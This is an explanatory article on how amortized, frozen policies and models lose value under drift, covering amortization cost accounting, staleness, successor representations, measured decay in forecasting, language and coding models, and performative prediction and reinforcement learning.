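# Nonstationary environments and the decay of policies trained once

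## What an amortized policy is and why drift matters to it

In artificial intelligence and control theory, a policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. A thermostat's policy is to turn the burner on below 19 degrees and off above 21. A chess program's policy is far larger and maps positions to moves. Some agents deliberate, working out each action at the moment of decision through search, planning or extended reasoning. Others rely on computation done earlier, during training, and a neural network then turns each observation into an action in a single quick calculation called a forward pass. Researchers call this advance computation amortization, after the accounting practice of spreading a cost over many years, and a policy that relies on it is an amortized policy. It becomes a frozen policy once its developers stop updating the network's weights, the numbers that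 training adjusts.

Stored answers can go out of date because the inputs an agent receives, the way the world responds to its actions (the dynamics), and the rewards for those actions can all change over time. Such change is called drift, and an environment with drift is nonstationary. For a controller trained to heat an office, the inputs drift if winters grow colder, the dynamics drift if the insulation decays, and the rewards drift if fuel doubles in price. A controller that plans with an accurate, current model of the building accounts for the change the next time it computes an action, while a frozen one keeps giving the answers that suited the earlier conditions.

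### Amos's formulation

The idea has many versions, and Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, puts them into one form. Let x be the situation, y a candidate answer, and f(y; x) a number that measures how bad y is as an answer to x. The best answer is then

y⋆(x) = the y that minimizes f(y; x).

A solver that deliberates searches for y⋆(x) afresh for every x. An amortized method needs two further ingredients: a probability distribution p(x), which gives how often each situation turns up, and a learned map ŷ(x; θ) from situations to answers, where θ stands for the network's weights. Training looks for the weights that make

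the average of f(ŷ(x; θ); x), with x drawn from p(x),

as small as possible. Where a stock of solved cases already exists, training can instead minimize the average squared distance between ŷ(x; θ) and y⋆(x).

For a robot, x is the set of joint angles and velocities, y is the torques to apply, and f is the negative of the total future reward expected from those torques. Many reinforcement learning methods, which train a policy by rewarding it for good outcomes, fit this scheme. Amos found that a trained policy for a simulated humanoid with 45 state variables and 17 torques produced actions roughly 1,000 times faster than a standard optimizer starting from scratch. For a variational autoencoder, a model that compresses images into a few numbers, the speedup was about 25,000 times, with a batch of 1,024 problems taking 0.4 milliseconds instead of about 8 seconds.

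A fully amortized network does not evaluate the objective f when it acts, and its weights reflect the mix of situations on which its developers trained it. In effect, p(x) stays fixed after training, even if the situations the network meets change. Marino, Piché and colleagues (2020) argue in *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization* that a network that maps states directly to actions cannot adjust to a new objective, because it receives feedback from the objective only during training, after it has produced its answer. Their alternative lets the network refine its answer over several steps using the gradient of the current objective, which restores some deliberation and some of the computation that deliberation requires.

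Amos assumes a fixed p(x) throughout and lists its shift over time among the open problems. He also suggests checking the quality of each answer and passing the bad ones to a slower solver. This works when checking an answer takes much less computation than finding one and the checking system has access to the current f.

### From reused inferences to amortized agents

The term comes from statistics, where researchers in the early 2010s began training networks to approximate probability calculations that they had previously run from scratch for each data point. In *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, Gershman and Goodman (2014) asked whether people do something similar. They observed that most inference algorithms are memoryless, so answering the same question twice takes twice as much computation.

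In one experiment, 146 participants read about a hierarchy of military officers whom an enemy was trying to bribe, then judged from the conduct of some officers whether another would defect. Their answers to a complex question correlated with their answers to a simpler question contained in it (a correlation of 0.28), but only when the simpler question came first. In a second, timed experiment, participants were faster under the same condition. The correlation is modest, but it points to a risk as well as a gain in efficiency, because reusing an answer also repeats any errors in it.

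Beren Millidge brought the distinction into the discussion of AI safety with Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. Direct optimization is what a planner does when it builds a tree of possible moves from the current position and picks the best. Amortized optimization learns a function from problems to solutions and afterwards only applies it. With more computing time, a planner can find behaviour quite unlike anything it did before, whereas an amortized agent in an unfamiliar situation depends entirely on how well its network generalizes from the training data. Millidge considers this partly an advantage, since an amortized agent's behaviour should stay close to what its developers have already seen and so be easier to predict. Under drift it is a liability, because behaviour that suited past conditions may no longer suit present ones.

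Most capable systems combine an amortized policy with planning. Game-playing programs such as AlphaGo use a learned policy to choose which moves the planner searches first, and Millidge describes step-by-step reasoning in language models as a basic form of planning on top of an amortized core. He reads the cognitive science as showing that people act largely on stored responses when a task is familiar, and plan when it is new and they have the energy.

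### Coherence and what it costs

An agent's choices are coherent if one set of preferences and one set of beliefs can explain them all. Suppose an assistant that books travel pays 40 euros in the morning to save its client an hour, then refuses in the afternoon to pay 10 euros to save the same client another hour, although nothing relevant has changed. Either choice is defensible alone, but no single value of the client's time can explain both.

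In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks to reproduce the judgements of Stockfish, a leading chess engine that searches through future moves, and then had the networks play without search. The resulting policy sometimes failed to make progress in overwhelmingly winning positions. If one move led to checkmate in three and another to checkmate in five, both received the top score, and the policy had no record of its earlier moves, so it could switch plans from one turn to the next. A won game could therefore end in a draw or even a loss, although each move was good on its own. Ruoss and colleagues fixed this by playing Stockfish's choice whenever the top five moves all scored above 99 per cent, which restored consistency by bringing back search. However, the problem came largely from the training target, which scored every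 forced win as 100 per cent and so did not distinguish short wins from long ones. A better target might have solved it without any search.

Ensuring consistency at run time generally takes a lot of computation. An agent that wanted to verify that its choices cohere would have to compare each new one with those it had made before or might make in other circumstances. A thousand choices form 499,500 pairs, and checking pairs is not enough, since three preferences can form a loop even when any two of them are compatible. Amortization could move this work into training, which would reward the network for choices that fit together across a huge range of situations until it produced such choices without a check. Most of the computation would then happen once, during training, and each later choice would need little.

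### The accounting for an unchanging world

If the world never changes, the sums are simple. Write C for the whole cost of training, including the cost of any solved examples, N for the number of decisions the policy will make, a for the cost of one forward pass and d for the cost of deliberating once. Then

- an amortized decision costs C/N + a;
- a deliberated decision costs d.

Provided a is smaller than d, amortization wins once N exceeds C/(d − a), and every decision after that widens its lead.

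Statistical inference allows a clean comparison because the same problem has both a slow solution and an amortized one. In *From Mice to Trains*, Jedhoff, Semenova and colleagues (2026) trained networks to estimate the parameters behind graphs, which are data made up of nodes and the links between them. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a sampling method, starts afresh on every data set. The networks train once, on simulated graphs, and then handle each new graph with negligible computation. The number of problems needed to make up the training time depends on the difference between d, the time the slow method takes per problem, and a, the time the amortized method takes. In Amos's timings for the variational autoencoder, d is about 8 seconds per batch and a is 0.4 milliseconds. At those rates, it would take about 450 batches to make up for an hour of training on the same hardware, so someone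 with only 100 batches to solve would finish sooner without training.

Some networks must be used far more than others before they save more computation than their training took. The network in *Near-instantaneous Atmospheric Retrievals and Model Comparison with FASTER* (2025), which infers the properties of an atmosphere from observations, takes about as much computation to train as one run of the conventional method, so it saves computation almost immediately. At the other extreme, Stockfish would have needed 8,864 days on a single processor just to label the largest chess training set used by Ruoss and colleagues, before any training of the network. In that time, the engine could choose some 510 million moves at roughly 1.5 seconds each. Ruoss and colleagues were testing what a network can learn, not trying to save computation, and they call their models impractically slow.

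The formula also assumes that both routes lead to equally good decisions, and often they do not. In a tournament among programs, the largest chess network reached an Elo rating (the usual scale of playing strength) of 2299, against 2711 for the version of Stockfish that had supplied its labels. At that difference, Stockfish can expect to score about nine points out of ten. *Amortized Bayesian Workflow* (2024) describes the same trade-off in statistics, where MCMC is reliable but slow and the amortized network is nearly instant but has weaker guarantees for any particular data set. It recommends using the network first and MCMC where diagnostics show it is needed. A fair comparison has to include the losses from the amortized policy's worse decisions.

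### Two different errors

An amortized policy loses some performance even without drift. The chess network fell short of Stockfish, which had labelled its training data, although the rules of chess had not changed. Marino and colleagues define a policy's amortization gap as the difference in performance between the network's output and the best policy of the same form. This gap is an error on situations like those in training. A larger network, more training or a few steps of refinement at decision time can shrink it. In the control tasks they studied, the gap harmed exploration during training more than the final score.

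Staleness is the extra loss from using a policy fitted to an earlier state of the world instead of one fitted to the present. The heating controller shows how it differs from the amortization gap. Suppose the office needs two minutes of burner time for each degree that it is too cold, but the trained network supplies 1.9. On a morning when the office is ten degrees too cold, the network runs the burner for 19 minutes instead of 20. If the loss is the square of the error, the amortization gap is 1. Then the insulation decays and each degree takes three minutes. The correct time is now 30 minutes, but the frozen network still outputs 19, so the loss is 121. A newly trained network with the same one-minute error would output 29 and have a loss of 1, so staleness accounts for 120 of the 121. Perfecting the old network would have helped little, because a flawless controller for the old building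 would output 20 and still have a loss of 100.

Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this point in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* Prior-data fitted networks train on vast numbers of artificial data sets so that they can make predictions about a new data set in one forward pass. The paper divides the error of such a network in use into three parts. Amortization error is the network's distance from the ideal predictor for its training distribution. Context error is the error that even this ideal predictor makes because it sees limited data. Prior error arises because the tasks in use differ from those in training. When the distribution of tasks changes, the ideal predictor changes with it, so even a network that exactly matched the ideal predictor for its training distribution would not match the new one.

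Their measurements show that the distinction matters in practice. Compared with a computationally intensive MCMC reference, the amortization error was small, though some of it persisted in cases that were rare in training, even in larger models. A network can therefore perform very well on its training distribution and still be exposed to any change in the world. Some changes may even lower its average error, if the new mix of tasks leans towards those it handles well. Hülskamp and colleagues consider a mismatch between artificial training data and real use, rather than a world that changes over time, but the same mathematics applies if one treats the distribution in use as the world at a later date.

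A change in the world causes problems for a policy only when it doesn't show in what the policy observes, or when it takes those observations outside what training covered. If the heating controller had received a reading of the insulation as part of x, and had been trained on buildings in all states of repair, it would already have learned how to respond as the insulation decayed.

In the accounting above, a single training run serves all N decisions, so C is counted once. This holds only if f and p(x) stay the same from the end of training for as long as the policy is used.

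## How a frozen policy loses value as the world changes

Both f and p(x) can change independently of the agent. Seasons change, parts wear out, parliaments pass laws and programmers update their software. How much value a frozen policy loses depends on the kind of change and on what the policy stored during training.

### Inputs, answers, rewards and dynamics

Many hospitals record diagnoses with codes from the International Classification of Diseases. When they switched from its ninth revision to its tenth, their patients had the same illnesses as before, but a model that read the codes received inputs that had never appeared in its training data. Most drift in inputs is gentler, with familiar cases becoming more or less common. A policy that handled every case perfectly would lose nothing from this, but a real network tends to do best on cases that were common in training, so its average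 performance falls if rare ones become common.

The right answer can also change while the input stays the same. For example, the correct answer to "Who is the prime minister of Japan?" depends on the date. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) treats such a fact as a function of time that stays constant during one person's tenure and changes when that tenure ends. A frozen language model keeps the function's value from when its training data ended. Comparing a model's wrong answer with the full list of office-holders shows whether it used to be right.

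Agents also face drift in rewards and dynamics. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (Chua, Precup and Richards, 2026) simulates both. In one task, an agent in a building with four rooms gained a point for reaching a green box and lost a point for reaching a yellow one, until the two rewards switched. The dynamics drifted too, because the floor grew more and less slippery, so a command to move one way sometimes moved the agent another way. Other tasks varied the mass of simulated walking bodies. A policy that has learned how hard to push with a light body will push with the wrong force in a heavy one, even though the goal is still to move forward.

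In Amos's notation, drift in the inputs changes their distribution p(x) but not the best answer y⋆(x), while drift in rewards or dynamics changes y⋆(x) itself. For an acting agent, the objective f depends on what each outcome is worth and which outcomes follow from an action. A network that maps observations directly to actions stores only the combined result, without a separate record of either.

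### A quantity that wanders

The simplest case of decay involves a single number, such as the average demand for a product. In each period the number takes a random step with mean zero and variance q, independent of all earlier steps. An agent estimates the number once and then freezes the estimate. After k periods the number has moved by the sum of k steps. When one squares that sum and takes the average, the products of different steps cancel out, because the steps are independent, and only the k variances remain. So

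expected squared error after k periods = e₀ + kq,

where e₀ is the error that the estimate had at the start and kq is staleness.

Let q be 0.01, and suppose the agent sees the number only through observations with noise of variance 1. A typical step is then 0.1, a tenth of the typical noise, and nobody could spot it in a single observation. After 100 periods, however, the added error is 1, as large as the noise. If the estimate was perfect at the start, its mean squared error in predicting the next observation has doubled from 1 to 2. After 400 periods it is 5. (An agent that kept updating its estimate could hold the error at a steady level.)

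How the error grows depends on how the number moves. If the number rises by 0.1 every period instead of stepping at random, after 100 periods it is 10 units from where it started and the squared error is 100. If it loses 1 per cent of its distance from a long-run average each period before taking its random step, the added error levels off at about 1. If it follows the seasons, the error grows for half a year and then shrinks as the old conditions return.

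Squared error penalizes every small displacement, but in many decisions small displacements cause no loss. An agent that only has to pick the better of two options loses nothing as their values change, until the order of the two values reverses.

### What was stored decides what goes stale

Suppose three agents each face two doors, the left leading to a room worth 10 and the right to a room worth 4. The first agent has stored only the action "go left". The second has stored where each door leads and, separately, what each room is worth. The third, a planner, keeps a map of single steps and works out its route when it has to choose. Then either the value of the first room falls to 2, or a builder swaps where the doors lead while the rooms keep their original values. The agents hear of the change and update whatever knowledge they can without walking the route again.

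| What the agent stored | First room falls from 10 to 2 | Doors swapped |
|---|---|---|
| The action | Goes left, gets 2 instead of 4 | Goes left, gets 4 instead of 10 |
| Where each door leads | Goes right, gets 4 | Goes left, gets 4 instead of 10 |
| A map of single steps | Goes right, gets 4 | Goes right, gets 10 |

The planner would also go left after the doors were swapped if its map were out of date. If the first room's value had fallen only to 5, all three would have been right to go left, and the stored action would have lost nothing.

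Researchers call a record of where each path leads a successor representation, an idea that Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. In larger problems it is a matrix M. Each entry gives how much time the agent can expect to spend in one state after starting from another, with later visits counting for less. *Reward Bases* gives a short derivation. Let r be the list of rewards in each state, T the matrix of probabilities of moving from one state to another under the current policy, and γ a number below 1 that discounts the future. The list of long-run values is then

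V = r + γTr + γ²T²r + … = (I + γT + γ²T² + …) r = M r,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves r as it is. The long sum over the future sits inside M, and the agent computes it in advance. For the left door in the example, M has a 1 for the first room and a 0 for the second, so the value is 1 × 10 + 0 × 4 = 10. When the first room falls to 2, one multiplication gives the new value of 2. M thus amortizes the prediction of where a path leads and leaves the rewards open. That suits a world in which goals change often and the layout seldom does.

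M can also become outdated when no door moves, because T depends on the agent's behaviour as well as on the doors. Suppose the room on the right holds two boxes, and the agent has always opened the one worth 4 because the other was empty. If someone puts 20 in the empty box, M still predicts a visit to the box worth 4, and the agent still goes left. The prediction is out of date because the best behaviour further along the path has changed.

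People partly show the same pattern of errors. *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017) tested 58 participants, who learned that each of two starting images led through a middle image to a final image with a reward. They then saw only the middle and final images, while the experimenters swapped either the rewards or the links between those images. Either swap reversed which starting image was better. When participants chose between the starting images again, they revised their preferences less and answered more slowly after a link swap than after a reward swap.

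Participants revised their choices more when the rewards changed than when the links between images changed. Because they never went back to the starting images, stored action values would have produced no revision in either case, while full planning would have produced equal revision in both. A pure successor representation would have adjusted only to the new rewards. Participants also adjusted somewhat to the new links, and the model that best fit their behavior combined a successor representation with planning.

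Momennejad and colleagues ran a second experiment to check whether people are simply worse at learning new links than new rewards. In it, 88 participants made choices in the rooms of a castle. One condition changed only the rewards, but in a way that altered the best choice in an intermediate room, as the newly filled box did. Participants switched their first choice less often than after an ordinary change in rewards, and about as often as after a change in the links, which is evidence against the simpler explanation. These worlds were tiny and fully predictable, though, so the result doesn't show how people divide the work in larger ones.

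In machine learning, successor features extend the idea to neural networks. Chua and colleagues note that researchers have mostly used them where the rewards change but the dynamics stay fixed. With slippery floors and changing body mass, the features themselves had to keep adapting.

### Measured decay in forecasting models

*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) is an early, broad study of how frozen models degrade over time. It covered 32 data sets from hospitals, airports, weather records and the stock market, and four standard types of model: a linear regression, two methods based on decision trees and a neural network. For each of the 128 pairings of data set and model, the researchers simulated thousands of deployments. Each time, they trained the model on one year of data up to a random date, froze it, tested it at a random later date and divided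 its later error by its error at the time of training. Performance degraded in 91 per cent of the pairings, even though the researchers had excluded data with abrupt changes and models that predicted badly to begin with.

The decay took several forms. Some errors grew gradually, at most linearly, as they do for the random walk. Other models worked well for a year and then failed abruptly. In some cases the typical error hardly changed while the gap between good and bad outcomes widened, which someone monitoring only the average would miss. Errors in predicting flight delays and patients' waiting times followed a yearly cycle, although the raw data showed no obvious seasonal pattern. The errors of a weather network trained on three months of data had a stronger yearly cycle and higher peaks than those of one trained on a full year.

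The average error of a frozen function can change only if the distribution of inputs and answers changes, so Vela and colleagues go too far when they conclude that ageing is a phenomenon of its own, which drift can trigger but not fully explain. One of their reasons is that they trained models at random dates, which should average out global trends in the data, but the random walk adds q per period whatever the starting date. Their comparisons do show that the amount of drift is a poor predictor of how much accuracy a model loses. On one data set, the neural network broke down after about a year, while the linear regression stayed accurate for several. Models extrapolate differently. A standard random forest, for instance, cannot predict a value above the highest it saw in training, whereas a linear model can extend a trend.

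### Staleness in language models

With language models, researchers can measure staleness directly by training a model on each year's text. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, did this with three large collections of web pages, using models of 411 million parameters. They write L(s,t) for the loss, on text from year t, of a model trained on text from year s. Their measure is

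L(s,t) − L(t,t),

the old model's loss minus that of a model trained on the test year itself. Suppose an old model's loss rises from 3.0 on its own year to 3.3 on a later one, and a model trained on the later year scores 3.2 there. Then 0.2 of the rise comes from harder text and only 0.1 from staleness.

In all three collections this excess loss was smallest for neighbouring years and grew smoothly with the distance between them. It was also larger for old models on new text, the situation deployed models face, than for new models on old text. The text had drifted steadily since 2013 in length, grammar and subject matter. Some of that drift came from a change in how the text was collected. In 2017 Common Crawl, the archive behind all three collections, widened its coverage, and the number of websites in them doubled or tripled. A model can therefore seem outdated on new web data partly because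 the crawler has visited different sites.

Without such a reference model, accuracy by year is hard to interpret. Thomas and colleagues also tested two versions of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in 2026. On more recent test items, the models were less accurate at predicting scientific citations but more accurate at answering questions about the news. The news questions end in 2020, so the rise in accuracy cannot show how the models performed after their training. It must reflect how hard each year's questions are, or how well the training data covered them.

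Code libraries allow a different control, because some of their functions change between versions and others do not. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models on 29 versions of the Python libraries PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. If newer versions had harder test items, accuracy should fall for both groups of functions. Accuracy stayed nearly flat for the unchanged functions, but for the changing ones most models did worse on more recent versions. GPT-5.4 scored 92.0 on the unchanged functions and 86.4 on the changing ones, and the largest Qwen3.5 model scored 80.2 and 68.9. The control is imperfect because the changing group includes newly added functions, and models have less code using them to learn from.

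Larger Qwen models scored higher but declined at the same rate. Allowing three of the models to reason at length raised their scores, but the gap widened just as fast from one version to the next. Telling a model which version to write for did not help either, because training had not taught the models what the version implied. Many of the errors were hard to notice because the models used familiar functions that still run.

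This decline starts before the end of the training data. Cipollone and colleagues report that closeness to a model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end, does not explain it. The 2026 study *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* similarly reports that accuracy on clinical guidelines fell roughly linearly as the guidelines got newer, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. A likely reason is that people keep writing about a guideline or a function for years after it appears, so the training data contain little about the newest ones. If so, a language model is fitted to a blend of past years and is already somewhat out of date when it is released.

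It is unclear whether better models lose accuracy more slowly as the world changes. In the library tests, newer generations partly closed the gap between changing and unchanged functions. However, *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), which covers questions about changing laws, cites earlier work in which newer models were more capable but often lost accuracy faster on events after their release. The two findings are compatible because a model with a higher score can drop further.

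### Software agents

*TestEvo-Bench* (2026) evaluated agents that write and run code, built on Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on writing new tests for a program and updating old tests after the program had changed. Success at writing new tests fell gradually as the code became more recent, even though the agents could inspect the current files rather than rely only on old training data. Success at updating old tests was mostly stable, perhaps because such updates follow patterns that have changed little over the years. Neither comparison controls for the difficulty of newer code.

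*SWE-Shift* (2026) saves an agent's state partway through a programming task and continues from there twice, once with nothing changed and once after an update to the workspace that affects the task but leaves it solvable. Since both runs start from the same point, the difficulty of the original task cannot explain the difference between them. Across 17 systems, including ones built on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, agents that succeeded under unchanged conditions often failed after the update. Some lost valid work they had already done, and some relied on evidence that no longer held. The agent's picture of its workspace, formed earlier in the same task, was out of date, rather than its weights.

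### Falling scores without drift

A score can fall after training for reasons other than drift. *Agent or Human?* (2026) studies detectors that judge whether an AI coding agent wrote a given commit, a recorded change to a program. Each detector was trained on all the data up to a given month, then frozen and tested on every later month. All detectors tested in the same month faced the same commits, so detectors of different ages can be compared on identical data. Performance changed over time, mostly because the test months differed from one another and less because of the time since training. A longer training history still helped in some cases, most clearly for detectors that used the vocabulary of Claude Code's commits.

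Memorized test questions are another source of error. If questions from before the cutoff were in the training data, a model may recall their answers, and its score will drop on later questions even if nothing in the world has changed. *Test of Time* (2025) used a language model to reword the programming problems in LiveCodeBench, a benchmark known for such a drop, without changing their solutions, and the drop disappeared. Eight leading models also showed no decay over 26 months on questions written by a language model from research papers, but they did show it on fill-in-the-blank questions made from the same papers. Rewording may hide memorization, or it may make the newer questions easier. Either way, the drop depended on the form of the questions, so it is weak evidence that the models' knowledge had gone out of date.

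### Fast and slow subjects

In practice, models decay at very different speeds in different subjects. In the hospital and weather data of Vela and colleagues, some models kept almost the same error for several years, even though patient numbers drifted down and the weather was strongly seasonal. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) count PyTorch and the programming forum StackOverflow among the rapidly evolving subjects, and mathematics and NumPy among the more stable ones.

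Thomas and colleagues found a similar spread when they compared training a model on all past web text with training it on only the last five years of that text. They measured how well old tests predicted which approach would do better the following year. On general web text, a test from five years earlier was right 51 per cent of the time, about as often as a coin toss, while on medical abstracts and research preprints, old tests remained about as reliable as recent ones. In computer security, they trained a model to classify the causes of software flaws. Training on examples from the latest year alone made the model an average of 2.63 percentage points more accurate in the next year than training on the same number of examples from all earlier years.

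## When the policy itself changes the world

Sometimes the policy itself causes the drift, unlike in the earlier cases, where the world would have changed anyway. A bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A navigation service that reports a clear road sends drivers onto it, which causes congestion. Researchers call a prediction or policy performative if using it changes the data or environment it was fitted to.

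The problem is older than machine learning. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in their survey *Performative Prediction*, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would alter the economy. In 1954 Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that a forecast can influence the outcome and still be correct. Suppose a newspaper forecasts a candidate's share of the vote. If it forecasts 0 per cent, the true share can only be the same or higher, and if it forecasts 100 per cent, the true share can only be the same or lower. As long as the result varies continuously with the forecast, the two must be equal somewhere in that range. In machine learning, the usual way to look for such a forecast is to retrain on the new data, deploy the new model and repeat.

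### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in the original *Performative Prediction*, write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with weights θ. In Amos's terms, the weights now influence the mix of situations and the right answers, both of which training treated as fixed. Deploying the same model always produces the same distribution, so this framework leaves out drift from other causes. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data it brings about:

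PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ).

A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that the first model's deployment produces. Retraining on those data would return the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data that its own deployment produces.

The two can differ. Suppose a model predicts whether students will pass an exam, giving group A a chance of ½ + θ and group B a chance of ½ − θ. Encouraged students work harder, so the true chances are ½ + 0.2 + 0.2θ and ½ − 0.2 − 0.2θ. (The numbers fill in an example from Perdomo and colleagues, with squared error as the loss.)

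| Model | θ | Predicted for group A | True chance for group A | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted before any deployment | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The stable model's predictions come true. The optimal model exaggerates, but its loss is lower because the exaggeration pushes outcomes further from 50 per cent, where they are hardest to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish between learning, which improves predictions by fitting the current data better, and steering, which improves them by making the data easier to predict. Replacing the stable model with the optimal one would raise the loss by 0.007 if the students did not react, but their reaction then lowers it by 0.011. This may not benefit anyone but the forecaster, since group B's chances fall.

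A developer can check whether a model is stable by collecting data after deployment and retraining. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that checking whether it is optimal is much harder, because that requires knowing what data every other model would have produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, where nothing in the data contradicts the model even if a better one exists.

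### When repeated retraining converges

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues depends on three quantities. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data move when the weights change by one unit. The smoothness β limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes as the data or the weights change. The curvature γ is the least steepness with which the loss bends upwards around its minimum. (In this theorem γ is not a discount factor.)

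If two models' weights are one unit apart, the data they produce differ by at most ε, so the gradients used in retraining differ by at most εβ. Because the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, the two retrained models end up at most εβ/γ apart. If ε is smaller than γ/β, this factor is below 1, so each round of retraining brings the models closer together, and retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. In the exam example, it goes from 0.2 to 0.24 to 0.248, removing four fifths of the remaining distance to 0.25 each time. The distance between a stable model and an optimal one is at most 2Lε/γ, where L measures how strongly the loss responds to a change in the data.

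Retraining can fail if any of these conditions does not hold. Suppose an outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise. No stable forecast exists, and a forecaster who retrains on the latest outcome will predict 1, 0, 1, 0 forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a real example of such a jump. Schools in Wisconsin give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and the students' actual chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff. Retraining can also fail when the loss has no curvature. If the loss is linear in the weights, retraining can swing them from one end of their allowed range to the other, even if the feedback is tiny.

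A stable model may also exist but be impractical to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that once εβ/γ is slightly above 1, finding even an approximately stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem with no known efficient algorithm.

Farina and Perdomo avoid both obstacles by no longer relying on a single model. If the forecaster in the example above starts at 0 and retrains on all past outcomes instead of the latest one, the forecasts run 0, 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½ and approach ½, which is the optimal forecast. More generally, if a learning method's average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, a system that picks at random among all the models the method has produced is close to stable, however the population responds. "Stable" has a weaker sense here, meaning only that no single model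 would have done better on average over the data that the whole mixture produced.

### Strong feedback and the stable signal

In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) studies feedback too strong for the original theorem, assuming that part of the outcome does not depend on the model. On a video platform, let f be a video's predicted watch time (not the objective f of the earlier sections) and f* its quality, which is the stable signal. The platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently, so the average watch time becomes αf* + βf, where α is the weight of quality and β the strength of the feedback. This β acts more like the ε of Perdomo and colleagues and is unrelated to their smoothness β.

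Retraining minimizes the squared error plus a penalty δf² on large predictions, a form of regularization. The minimum lies at the average watch time divided by 1 + δ, so

f(t+1) = (αf* + βf(t)) / (1 + δ).

With αf* = 1 and a first prediction of 0, the loop behaves as follows.

| Feedback β | Penalty δ | Successive predictions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75 | Approaches 2 |
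| 1.2 | 0 | 0, 1, 2.2, 3.64 | Grows without limit |
| 1.2 | 1 | 0, 0.5, 0.8, 0.98 | Approaches 1.25 |

Each round multiplies the distance to the fixed point by β/(1 + δ), so the loop converges when β lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. A negative β describes self-defeating predictions, such as traffic forecasts, and makes successive predictions fall on alternate sides of the fixed point.

Developers normally use such a penalty to stop a model from fitting noise. Here it stabilizes the feedback loop but makes the predictions inaccurate. At a prediction of 1.25, the average watch time is 1 + 1.2 × 1.25 = 2.5, twice what the model predicts. Without the penalty, the loop's fixed point is −5, an impossible watch time, and retraining moves predictions away from it. The penalty does preserve the ranking, since a video of half the quality settles at a prediction of 0.625.

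Hardt concludes that if clicks depend 90 per cent on a platform's own ranking and 10 per cent on quality, retraining will eventually settle on quality. This holds if the feedback is equally strong for every video. Hardt also gives a formula for feedback that varies: a video with stable part s and feedback strength β settles at s/(1 + δ − β). With δ = 1, a video with s = 1 and β = 0.5 settles at 0.67, while a worse one with s = 0.8 and β = 1.2 settles at 1. The platform would rank the worse video first because promotion does more for it.

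An operator can sometimes calculate the strength of the feedback without waiting for convergence. In the last row of the table, the prediction rises by 0.5 and then by 0.3. The ratio, 0.6, is β/(1 + δ), so β is 1.2. But if quality or the feedback drifts between rounds, the ratio no longer gives β.

### Policies that act

Performative reinforcement learning studies settings where deploying a policy can change the environment's dynamics as well as its rewards. Deploying a policy π produces an environment M(π), and π is stable if it is the best policy for M(π). It is optimal if it earns at least as much in M(π) as any other policy π′ would earn in M(π′). As Chen and Huang (2025) note in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, earlier methods aimed for stable policies, which can fall short of the optimum by a fixed amount. Their algorithm tries slightly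 different policies and estimates how the total reward changes, including the effect of the environment's response. It provably reaches the optimum if the environment responds smoothly, the agent visits every state often enough and a bonus for random behaviour outweighs the environment's response. Because the objective includes that bonus, this optimum is not quite the same as the optimum for reward alone.

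Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, asks whether mixtures restore stability for policies as they do for predictions. The test for stability holds fixed all the environments that a mixture has produced. The mixture is globally stable if no other policy would have earned more in them on average, and locally stable if no small step towards another policy would have helped. Both definitions add up the gains from acting differently in each state, but local stability weights the states by how often the deployed policies visit them, and global stability by how often the alternative policy would. Mandal proves that mixtures can always reach local stability, even if the environment responds abruptly. After T rounds of gradually shifting probability towards actions that did well, the remaining gap is at most proportional to 1/√T.

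An example called the survival chain shows that global stability can fail. Suppose an agent must pass ten stages in a row to earn anything, and chooses between two actions at each stage. In world A, action 1 is safe and action 2 ends the run with probability 0.2. In world B, the actions are reversed. The environment becomes whichever world is worse for the agent's deployed policy. The agent's best policy is to choose between the actions with equal probability at every stage, which gives it a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, chance of passing all ten stages.

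The agent could instead use one of two fixed policies, each of which always chooses the same action. In either world, one is certain to get through and the other has a 0.8¹⁰, or 11 per cent, chance, so they average 55 per cent. Whatever mixture the agent has deployed, at least one fixed policy would therefore have beaten it by 20 percentage points in hindsight. But if the agent switched to that policy, the environment would change to the world in which its chosen action is dangerous. An agent that always retrained on its latest environment would alternate between the two fixed policies and get through 11 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for the unstable random policy.

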